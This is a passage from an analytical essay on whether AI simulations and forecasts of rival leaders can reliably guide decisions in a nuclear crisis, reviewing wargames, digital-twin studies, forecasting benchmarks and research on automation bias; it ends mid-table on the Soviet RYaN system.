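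A simulation can also make a rival look too peaceful. Staff who had read that language models tend to escalate might instruct a model to consider de-escalation, and then report that the adversary was likely to back down. Keay's simulations, in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited, could make a strike look less risky than it is. American staff who had used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to play China in Fitoussi's scenario would have seen a rival that held its fire every time, for reasons that may have been unrelated to China.

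## Can a model tell what a particular adversary intends?

A simulated rival could have none of these biases and still be wrong about the president it represents. Its behaviour might be plausible, meaning people who know the country see nothing in it that the real government wouldn't do. It might be typical of the state, meaning that over many crises it threatens, attacks and backs down about as often as the real government does. Or it might be correct, meaning it matches what the real president will do in this crisis. A leader deciding whether to strike needs the simulation to be correct, but its plausibility is much easier to test.

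Suppose a government has sent out its mobile launchers ten times, bluffing eight times and attacking a neighbour twice. A simulation in which it bluffs in 80 of 100 runs matches that record. But if the simulation would also have shown 80 bluffs before each of the two attacks, it is no more useful than counting past cases. Experts reading the transcripts might find both the bluffs and the attacks plausible, although at most one of the two can be what the government intends in the present crisis.

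Experts can even prefer a simulation that is wrong. Some American analysts doubted in September 1962 that Khrushchev would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They would probably have found a cautious simulation of him realistic, and it would have misled them.

### An AI-run Russia in the Arctic

The wargame that Wolfe describes is one of the more careful tests of plausibility. George Mason University's National Security Institute ran it in November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played their own side, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. The game's five turns covered about a day of the crisis according to the main text, though an appendix gives a day for each turn.

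The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and required ChatGPT to consider Russia's priorities, subtract a penalty for escalation, and produce one national decision per turn. The penalty averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability within Russia. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then assessed how realistic the decisions were.

They recognised much of the behaviour. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began undersea operations that Russia could deny. The allies split over whether to keep up the pressure. But some details were wrong. ChatGPT offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't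 export to Poland, and justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime convention that doesn't provide for such zones.

The specialists' main criticism was that the simulated Russia was too rational. It made no nuclear threats, took no disproportionate action, and never had Putin privately pressure another leader. One specialist compared real Russian escalation to a repeated game of chicken, but the simulation showed little of this. It also lacked the suspicion with which, in the specialists' view, Russian leaders regard even well-intentioned Western moves. In a nuclear crisis, NATO leaders who relied on such a simulation might not realise that their own precautions were frightening Moscow.

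Many of these gaps came from the prompt. Its penalty encouraged caution. The prompt gave Putin's regime the largest weight but included nothing about his tolerance for risk, what he would find humiliating or how he likes to send signals. It also left out the GRU, the military intelligence agency behind much of Russia's covert action. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by only 0.1, which hardly changed what ChatGPT did. Some participants felt the pressure continued whatever NATO tried, and a simulation like that can't show whether a concession would end the crisis. Wolfe also suspects that language models tend to give measured, consensus-style answers because of their training texts.

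Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader that includes events, such as a humiliation, that would sharply raise his appetite for risk. Experts would probably find the resulting simulation more realistic. But if experts had written the profile, their approval would mostly show that the model had followed it. It would be weak evidence about what the real Putin would do.

### Matching a group but not its members

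A simulation can resemble a group of people quite well and still fail to distinguish between its members. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the same wargame. The experts formed 21 teams to advise an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The models simulated whole teams of experts, including their discussions.

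Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of simulated players with those of experts across 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 roughly matched them on eight. Changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference to their choices, even when the researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath". The simulated players also seldom disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Real cabinets do disagree, and the outcome of a nuclear crisis may depend on whose argument wins.

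Longer simulated discussions brought the models' aggressiveness closer to that of the human expert teams, but they also led the models to choose too many actions compared with those teams.

Both models are now very old, and newer ones respond to some differences in role. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, for example, changing the country changed how often models chose nuclear options. To simulate a particular leader, a model has to respond to the description it is given, but its response also has to match how that leader really differs from others.

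### AI replicas of real people

Researchers have tested how well language models can predict a particular person's answers, using replicas of ordinary people known as digital twins. They give a model detailed information about one person, ask it new questions, and compare its answers with that person's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes one set of replicas, built from interviews and surveys, that predicted people's answers 86 percent as well as the people's own earlier answers did. Another set, which used more than 500 answers from each person, reached about 88 percent.

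*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this second set of replicas in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article, and compared them with models that had much less information. It measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the predicted and actual answers, as a share of the scale's range. A prediction that is off by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore scores 0.83.

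| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Replicas given the hundreds of extra answers were not significantly more accurate than those given only the 14 demographic facts. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had replicas that did the same, but 0.20 is low. If the answers followed a bell curve, comparing two people's replicas would correctly show which person had given the higher answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A replica can therefore be fairly accurate just by answering as an average person would. Peng and colleagues also found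 that their replicas were too rational, like ChatGPT's Russia.

More recent work has produced similar findings. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that models often achieved low average error by giving answers close to the population norm. GPT-4 was a partial exception. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals.

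A president might be harder to simulate than a survey participant. Few people have held such a job, so the average person is a poor substitute, and no rival president will answer 500 questions honestly for a foreign intelligence service. But a president may have left decades of speeches and decisions, which most participants have not. The CIA has not published comparable results for its virtual leaders. An agency could repeat Peng and colleagues' comparison by giving one simulation the president's full profile and another only the president's country and office. If the full profile didn't improve predictions of everyday decisions, such as whether the president would dismiss a minister or attend a summit, there would be little reason to trust it in a crisis.

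### Forecasting what governments will do

AI does much better at forecasting ordinary events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. That September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest on a wide variety of events.

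In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 results, four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

These results have less clear implications for reading an adversary's intentions. In a reply titled *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that ForecastBench's human results date from 2024 and that few of its questions resemble a new geopolitical crisis. One question, for example, is whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. *The Copier Line*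 (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price it received. Forecasts that match the market are useful, but a market price can't reflect a decision that only a president and two generals know about.

Leaders also need conditional forecasts, such as whether the rival will attack if they disperse their own missiles and whether it will hold back if they don't. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to him in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

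Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader. Governments disperse missiles mostly when they already fear an attack, so attacks may often follow dispersals even if dispersing prevents some of them. A leader deciding whether to disperse missiles needs to know what effect doing so would have. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This could show whether an AI can predict the effects of decisions in Freeciv, though real leaders may not behave like the game's players.

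### Forecasting a real war as it began

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the closest test to a real crisis. It covers the start of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, using five models whose training had ended before the war, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash. At each of 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, the models received only news articles from before that point. Across all 11 points, they gave probabilities for 42 possible developments.

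The score was 1 minus the average gap between the probability a model gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that always answered 50 percent would therefore get 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects, at 0.79, and scored 0.67 both on political signalling and on whether the war would spread or cross new thresholds. These scores call for some caution because the formula rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a model that answers 70 percent would score 0.58 on average, while one that answers 100 percent would score 0.70.

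On 27 February, the day before the strikes on Iran began, the models had to judge what President Trump intended. American forces had gathered near Iran, but talks in Geneva were reportedly making progress. All the models treated strikes as a serious possibility, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini also gave the talks considerable weight. GPT-5.4 wrote that Trump "appears to want leverage, not necessarily war for its own sake". Claude argued that the build-up had created its own momentum and gave diplomacy a much lower chance.

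Claude had the same articles as the others and interpreted them better. But four days later, on questions about whether more countries would join the war or send in ground troops, its score fell to 0.35, the lowest of the five and well below what it would have got by always answering 50 percent. A leader who trusted Claude after its first success would have relied on it at the wrong time. In Payne's games, too, models forecast many moves fairly well but missed some of the largest escalations.

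### Iran's strike on Al Udeid as a test case

Nobody has tested Johnson's suggestion that AI might have missed the restraint in Iran's June 2025 attack on an American base in Qatar. The attack is a good test case because Iran's words did not match its actions.

On 23 June, the day after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid* quotes Iran's Revolutionary Guards calling the attack "devastating and powerful". Iran's security council claimed to have "obliterated" the base, according to RANE (2025), a risk-analysis firm. Yet Iran had fired 14 missiles, matching the number of bombs the Americans had dropped. Iran said it chose the base because it was outside populated areas (Fortune, 2025). Trump said Iran had given advance warning, and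 there were no casualties.

Human analysts recognised the restraint within hours. RANE described the attack that day as an offer to ease tensions. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reached a similar conclusion that evening, partly because Qatar said people had left the base beforehand and satellite images from 17 June showed unsheltered aircraft had gone. The warning alone would have been weaker evidence, because the United States had similar notice of an earlier Iranian attack on the Ain al Asad base in Iraq that still injured at least 64 Americans.

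Asking a current model about Al Udeid wouldn't be a fair test, because it already has information about the outcome. Telling it to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on nine models and 470 forecasting questions, and found that they did not reliably make the models answer as if they lacked the information. The models in the 2026 war study also had articles about Iran's restrained response the year before. Claude's output described Iran as having "responded weakly". Interpreting the response as weakness rather than deliberate restraint could lead to a different policy the next time.

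A fair test would use a model whose training ended before 23 June 2025. The model would receive only what analysts had at three moments: before the launch, while the missiles were in the air, and after Qatar announced that there were no casualties. At each point, the model and human analysts would use the same files to estimate the chance that Iran would attack American forces again within two weeks. Researchers can check those estimates against events, whereas Iran's motive is still partly an inference because its leaders' deliberations remain secret.

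One version of the files should include the private warning and another should leave it out. If the model identified the restraint only with the warning, its success would depend on whether the intelligence service had passed that message on. Researchers could also change the facts so that the base was full and Iran had warned nobody. A model that was using those signals should give a higher chance of further attacks in that case.

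One case would not be enough, since a model that classified every attack as restrained would get this one right. The test would need other attacks, including some that opened a longer campaign. Suppose researchers found 20 attacks, half of which opened longer campaigns. Coin flips would classify 15 or more correctly in only 2 percent of such tests, while an analyst or model with 80 percent accuracy would do so in about 80 percent of them. For the newest models, researchers would have to record predictions during future crises and check them afterwards.

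### What better models may not overcome

A model that passes such tests might still be unable to show what a rival president has decided. Better models can extract more from the available evidence, for instance by detecting that aircraft have left a base. But if the evidence would be the same whether the president had chosen to attack or to bluff, better analysis can't determine which. An intercepted order or a report from someone present when the decision was made might. Better intelligence would therefore do more than a better model to overcome secrecy, although a model could help analysts find the important report among thousands.

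Even reports from a source in the room could be misleading if the leader hasn't decided what to do. In October 1962, a Soviet spy in Kennedy's meetings could have reported the plan to retaliate for any attack on a U-2, and a simulation using that report would probably have predicted an airstrike that Kennedy never ordered. When a leader is undecided, a well-calibrated forecast may have to stay near 50 percent. A model could still help by identifying what might sway the leader, such as a private offer or one more casualty.

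The leader may also not be the person who acts. Soviet officers shot down the U-2 without Khrushchev's approval, so a perfect simulation of Khrushchev would not have predicted it. The specialists in Wolfe's study noticed a related weakness in ChatGPT's simulated Russia, which carried out its plans without the failed communications, corruption and distorted reports that often hamper the real one. Better models could reduce this problem if their builders simulated the whole chain of command and had good intelligence about how it works.

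Deception is harder to overcome. Bargaining theory explains why rivals have reasons to misrepresent what they want. A good model might detect claims that don't fit the facts, as when Iran boasted of obliterating an empty base, but a government planning a surprise attack would try to leave no such contradictions. It might keep negotiating in good humour until the morning of the attack. Intelligence that the rival doesn't know about would help more than further analysis of its public behaviour. Even a model that has detected deception in the past may stop doing so, because rivals can learn which signals it relies on.

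There is no record of past nuclear wars to learn from, and better models or better intelligence cannot supply one. Forecasting systems can learn from many elections, ceasefires and conventional attacks, and the 2026 war has added more examples, but skill at predicting these events may not carry over to a nuclear crisis.

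## Do vivid scenarios and machine estimates change people's judgement?

A leader can act on a simulation even if it has no reliable information about what the rival has decided. How much this helps or harms depends partly on how people respond to a story about the rival's next moves and to a numerical estimate of their likelihood. Psychologists have studied both responses for decades, mostly with students and members of the public.

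### Imagining an outcome

Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

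Carroll also asked some students to explain why the imagined outcome would happen, but this made no further difference. If the same is true in a crisis, a description of the simulated president's attack would still affect leaders even if staff cut his reasons from the briefing.

A book chapter co-written by Reynolds, a psychologist at Arizona State University, lists several experiments with similar results. In one, people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining an event also affected whether people later complied with a request. Compliance is closer to what matters in a crisis than a questionnaire answer is, although nobody in these experiments had responsibility comparable to a president's.

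### Adding detail

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. Two psychologists tested this in July 1982 at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Their 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

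The second event can't be more likely than the first, because whenever it happens, the first has happened too. But the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. The forecasters made a similar mistake about oil, and 245 students had made one about floods that April:

| Event in 1983 | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
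| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (with a Soviet invasion of Poland) |
| 30 percent fall in American oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% (with a dramatic rise in oil prices) |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (after a Californian earthquake) |

Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. A leader who receives a single detailed briefing is in the same position.

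Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. The same researchers described a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction to 171 students and asked them to rank possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. One group's list included the statement that he had killed an employee, and 23 percent ranked this above drug addiction. The other group's version added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, and 50 percent ranked it above drug addiction, even though it can't be more likely than the shorter statement, which allows for any motive.

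A simulated president who attacks will usually give a reason. If an official had thought an attack possible but couldn't see why the president would want it, that reason may make it seem more likely. Carroll's students had to come up with their own explanations, and a ready-made motive may be more persuasive.

It is hard to know how much this would matter in a crisis. The Istanbul forecasters' average estimates stayed below half a percent, far below any level at which a leader would consider striking first. But the odds they gave were about 3.4 times higher when the scenario included the invasion of Poland. If a vivid story raised the odds as much for a leader who already put the chance of an attack at 20 percent, that estimate would rise to 46 percent without any new evidence. It is unclear whether the effect is as strong for events that people already consider fairly likely.

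McDermott cites a 1989 study by Scott Plous in which people considered a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union more likely than nuclear war in general. The study was mainly about anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to an initial figure even when it is irrelevant. Any display that opens with a percentage could cause anchoring. An official in the fictional Indian crisis who distrusted the system's estimate of 74 percent might have lowered it only to 50, even though the convoys and road closures justified an estimate of about 22.

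### Considering many alternatives

Supporters of simulations hope that seeing many possible futures will make leaders less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how experts on world politics think about alternative histories, including different endings to the Cuban missile crisis. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory tended to reject claims that events could easily have turned out differently. But many experts surprised themselves when encouraged to work through what-if scenarios, which supports the case for using simulations this way.

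Tetlock and Lebow also found that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a crisis will end in fighting. A simulation then shows four separate ways in which fighting could start, and the official gives them probabilities of 10, 8, 7 and 5 percent. These add up to 30 percent, although the crisis has not changed. The error could be larger with 200 scenarios than with four. Staff can catch it by comparing the sum with the official's original estimate, but only if someone wrote that estimate down first.

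### Taking advice from a machine

People who receive a machine's estimate also have to decide how much weight to give it. Automation bias can lead them to act on bad advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies in about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and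 others as still being tested and trained.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 19 percent for people least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those moderately familiar and 22 percent for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more also recognise its limits.

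Other influences were smaller. With AI advice, harder rounds raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points. These rounds gave people less time and also hid more features, so the result can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate by 1.7 points, and each additional correct answer in five practice rounds lowered it by about 1 point. People changed their answers most often for the human analyst when advisers were supposedly well tested, but more often for the AI when advisers were still in testing.

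These rates are an imperfect measure of automation bias because they include changes made after good advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

### Future officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. (Elsewhere the article gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent, a similar ratio.) The cadets also responded to how well tested an adviser was said to be, which made little difference to the civilians.

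The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were both more enthusiastic about its uses and more worried about its dangers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may help officers trust it about as much as they should, though they acknowledge they can't prove this.

There are other possible explanations. The cadets answered 77 percent of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, so they needed advice less. And the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a language model. The task, recognising an aircraft by its wings and tail, is also very different from judging a president's intentions. Both groups practised with immediate feedback, which officials cannot do before their first nuclear crisis.

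### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Both kinds of mistake have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

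People may check a machine's output least when it has usually been right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made significantly more errors from relying too much on an automated aid (automation bias) when the aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Leaders might therefore give little scrutiny to a simulation's first prediction of an attack if it had correctly predicted minor diplomatic moves for a year.

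Trust also seems to depend on whether the machine agrees with its users. The European Leadership Network held a workshop in which groups worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. The first round had no disruptive technology, and the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruptions. The third kept these and added warnings at points where bias might affect a decision.

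Groups tended to treat the AI's output as confirmation when it fitted their expectations, and were more likely to set it aside than explore it when it didn't. A leader who did the same would resemble the suspicious leader described earlier, who accepted warnings and dismissed reassurance. Participants said that clear graphics made the output seem credible even when they couldn't see the logic behind it. They also worried that leaders might take more risks if the predicted chance of conflict was low.

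Workshop participants suggested that people who were unsure of themselves might rely too heavily on the system. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people who did worse in practice rounds were slightly easier to sway. But the workshop report doesn't give figures for how often groups followed or ignored the AI. Every group also played the rounds in sequence, so later decisions could have changed simply because people already knew the crisis. The workshop's findings are therefore best read as informed people's impressions.

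### Whether AI shortens deliberation

Critics often warn that military AI will leave people less time to think. It can speed up the collection of information. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using the Maven system, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

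Leaders may still take a long time to decide what to do with that information, as they did in the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan wargame, where they stopped to question the AI's recommendations. The wargame shows that AI doesn't always shorten deliberation, but a single exercise can't show that AI usually lengthens it. The players may have been unusually careful because the system was new to them, and they might have accepted its recommendations much faster once they were used to it.

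Accounts differ on what happened once Israel routinely used Lavender, a system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that human checks on a target took as little as 20 seconds, but a European Leadership Network commentary notes that their testimony remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues say early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

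How a staff uses the time it saves may matter more than how fast the software is. Suppose an ultimatum expires in 12 hours and, without AI, the staff needs eight to prepare an assessment, which leaves four for discussion. If a simulation cuts the preparation to two hours, leaders could spend three hours questioning the assessment and still have seven for other matters, such as what to offer the rival. But if everyone expects a decision as soon as the assessment is ready, leaders will have less time to think than before. Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop expected a similar effect, in which the timing of a system's alerts would set the pace of a group's discussion.

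### Remedies and their cost in time

One of the easiest remedies is for officials to spend a few minutes writing down their own estimates before they see the simulation's. Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answers first, and many still changed them after receiving advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first made people less likely to be swayed. But whoever chairs the meeting can use the written estimates to see how far the simulation has moved the group.

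Better evidence supports changing how staff ask for an estimate. In the study that tested the forecasters in Istanbul, students also estimated what percentage of a sample of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of students gave the second group a higher figure, although it can't be larger than the first. That share fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25 percent when the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes.

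Officials could do something similar. Before reading a story about why a crisis might lead to an attack, they could estimate how many of 100 comparable crises would. That would also make them think about the base rate. However, the students only had to avoid a mistake in logic, while officials may disagree about which crises are comparable.

McDermott recommends that people consider other explanations for an adversary's behaviour and ask explicitly why their own explanation might be wrong. She also suggests appointing a devil's advocate, but warns that groups often win over or sideline the person in that role. In 1980 Cyrus Vance opposed a mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran, and President Carter became so frustrated by this that he held the decisive meetings when Vance couldn't attend.

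Tetlock and Lebow's findings suggest keeping the list of alternatives short, or at least checking that their probabilities add up to 100%. Asking the model to explain its output may not be a good substitute for these steps. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

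The evidence for forced pauses in a nuclear crisis comes mostly from medicine. McDermott proposes checklists that would require leaders to answer questions, such as what their critical values are, before they authorise a nuclear launch. She credits hospital checklists with saving more than 100,000 lives a year. But hospitals can test a checklist by counting deaths over thousands of similar procedures, while a nuclear checklist might never be tested in a real crisis. She also wants leaders to practise using the checklists before a crisis, which makes sense because people under pressure will probably skip an unfamiliar step.

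Training might help, but a little of it could make matters worse. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate familiarity with AI changed their answers more often than people with almost none. They compared different people, so their results don't show what happens as one person learns, but they are a reason to test officials after a short course rather than assume it worked. McDermott suggests copying weather forecasters, who learn from quick feedback. Officials could practise this way on minor disputes, with and without a simulation, and find out when its advice had misled them.

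On-screen warnings about bias are also cheap, but the European Leadership Network's report gives no figures on whether its warnings changed decisions.

A staff could probably complete most of these steps in an hour or two for each important simulation, so there would be time for them in a crisis that lasts for days. McDermott notes that leaders often feel they don't have the time. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles won't have it, and only earlier preparation can help. An estimate written down that morning, with the reasons for it, would at least give the president something to weigh the warning against.

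### An experiment that could measure the effect

No known study tests how real decision-makers respond to AI-generated simulations of an adversary in a nuclear crisis. The forecasters in Istanbul read about a superpower crisis but had no decision to make, and the cadets made decisions that didn't require them to work out anyone's intentions.

Experimental wargaming could bring these elements together. As the European Leadership Network describes the method, researchers simplify a wargame so that they can change one feature, such as whether players have AI support, and play it dozens or even hundreds of times. For this question, the players should be serving or former ministers, officers and intelligence officials. Every team would get the same intelligence about a rival whose missile launchers had left their bases, and the researchers would randomly assign teams to one of four groups:

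| Group | What the team receives besides the intelligence |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | A human analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack |
| C | The same estimate, described as the result of a simulation |
| D | The same estimate and description, with the simulated president's reasoning and an animation of the attack |

Comparing B with C would show whether people treat a number differently because it came from a machine. Comparing C with D would show how adding the story affects their judgement. The estimate should point towards the rival's actual plan in some games and away from it in others, so that researchers could tell helpful influence from harmful. They would record each player's estimate before and after the advice, how long the team deliberated, and whether it raised its alert level, contacted the rival or offered a concession.

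Such an experiment would need many teams. If 30 percent of teams in one group would raise their alert level and 60 percent in another, researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require 168 teams, or 840 people if each team had five members, whereas the CSIS games had 29 players in total. Researchers could start with only groups A and D, which would require 84 teams. They could also have each team play several crises, although a team misled once by a simulation would probably be more suspicious the next time.

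## Could two sides' simulations drive each other towards war?

The rival in such an experiment would follow a plan the researchers wrote in advance. A real rival would react to what the leaders did and might run its own simulations. In the feedback loop that Johnson fears, a warning prompts leaders to take a precaution, the precaution alarms the rival, and the rival's response produces a stronger warning.

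### Johnson's Taiwan crisis in numbers

Johnson's short story about Taiwan, set in 2028, follows this loop. An American carrier group has moved closer to the island after Chinese military drills. Starfire, an AI system at the American headquarters for the Pacific, puts the chance that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours at 82 percent. One officer suggests China may be holding an exercise or making a show of force, and another points out private diplomatic channels are still open. The admiral replies that they can't risk another Pearl Harbor. American forces raise their alert level, bring in reinforcements and disperse aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

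Chinese commanders think the United States is preparing to destroy their leadership. Their own system gives a 91 percent chance of an American strike within 48 hours, and China mobilises its missile brigades. Starfire's estimate then rises to 95 percent.

An 82 percent chance means odds of about 4.6 to 1, and a 95 percent chance means odds of 19 to 1. The rise is therefore justified only if China was about 4.2 times as likely to mobilise if it was planning a strike as if it wasn't. That ratio might be reasonable if China had mobilised unprompted, but it had just watched American forces go on alert. If China would respond to such an alert by mobilising with probability 0.9 when planning a strike and 0.8 when not, the ratio is only 1.125, and the estimate should rise to about 84 percent.

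The answer depends heavily on how a China with no plan to strike would react to the alert:

| Chance that China would mobilise without planning a strike | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after China mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 82% |

The difference between 84 and 95 percent could decide whether a leader strikes. In the earlier example of a rival whose forces would mostly survive a first strike, striking looked better only above 90 percent.

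The error also grows with every round. If leaders start with an estimate of 20 percent and the two sides go through three rounds of alerts, a ratio of 1.125 each time raises the estimate to 26 percent. A ratio of 4.2 raises it to 95 percent, even though the rival has only responded. But correcting this error would not make the starting figure more reliable. If Starfire's 82 percent was badly wrong, the correctly updated figure of 84 percent would be too.

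### What a system must know about its own side

To avoid this mistake, a system needs a record of its own side's alerts, exercises, reconnaissance flights, submarine patrols, cyber operations and threats. It also needs information on which of these the rival could have noticed, and when. Starfire would have needed the time of the American dispersal, an assessment of whether Chinese satellites had seen it, and examples of how Chinese missile brigades had responded to earlier alerts.

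Armed forces often keep such information from their own intelligence analysts. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review of the early 1980s by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reported that many officials could not match secret American activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. American commanders had a great deal of freedom in how they exercised their forces, and some did so more aggressively than others. The intelligence agencies didn't attempt the comparison in their 1988 reassessment, and the board didn't make a systematic one either, though it learned enough to recommend one.

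A rival's move is less likely to be a response to an alert if it began before the alert, but rivals also react to things they expect. In 1983, for example, the Soviet military began preparing on 20 October for a NATO exercise that started on 7 November.

A system could also make the opposite mistake and explain every hostile move as a reaction. When the likelihood ratio is close to 1, a mobilisation is weak evidence of an attack and no evidence of peaceful intent. Analysts then need to look for steps that fear alone wouldn't explain. In the Taiwan crisis, loading troops onto landing ships would do little to protect China from an American strike, so it would be stronger evidence of an attack than mobilising missiles.

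### How the Soviet Union scored the danger of attack

The closest historical case is RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of a Western nuclear attack. It accompanied an intelligence alert that began in 1981, as Fischer recounts in the CIA monograph *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997).

According to the board, RYaN's computer model gave the combined economic, military and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

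| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
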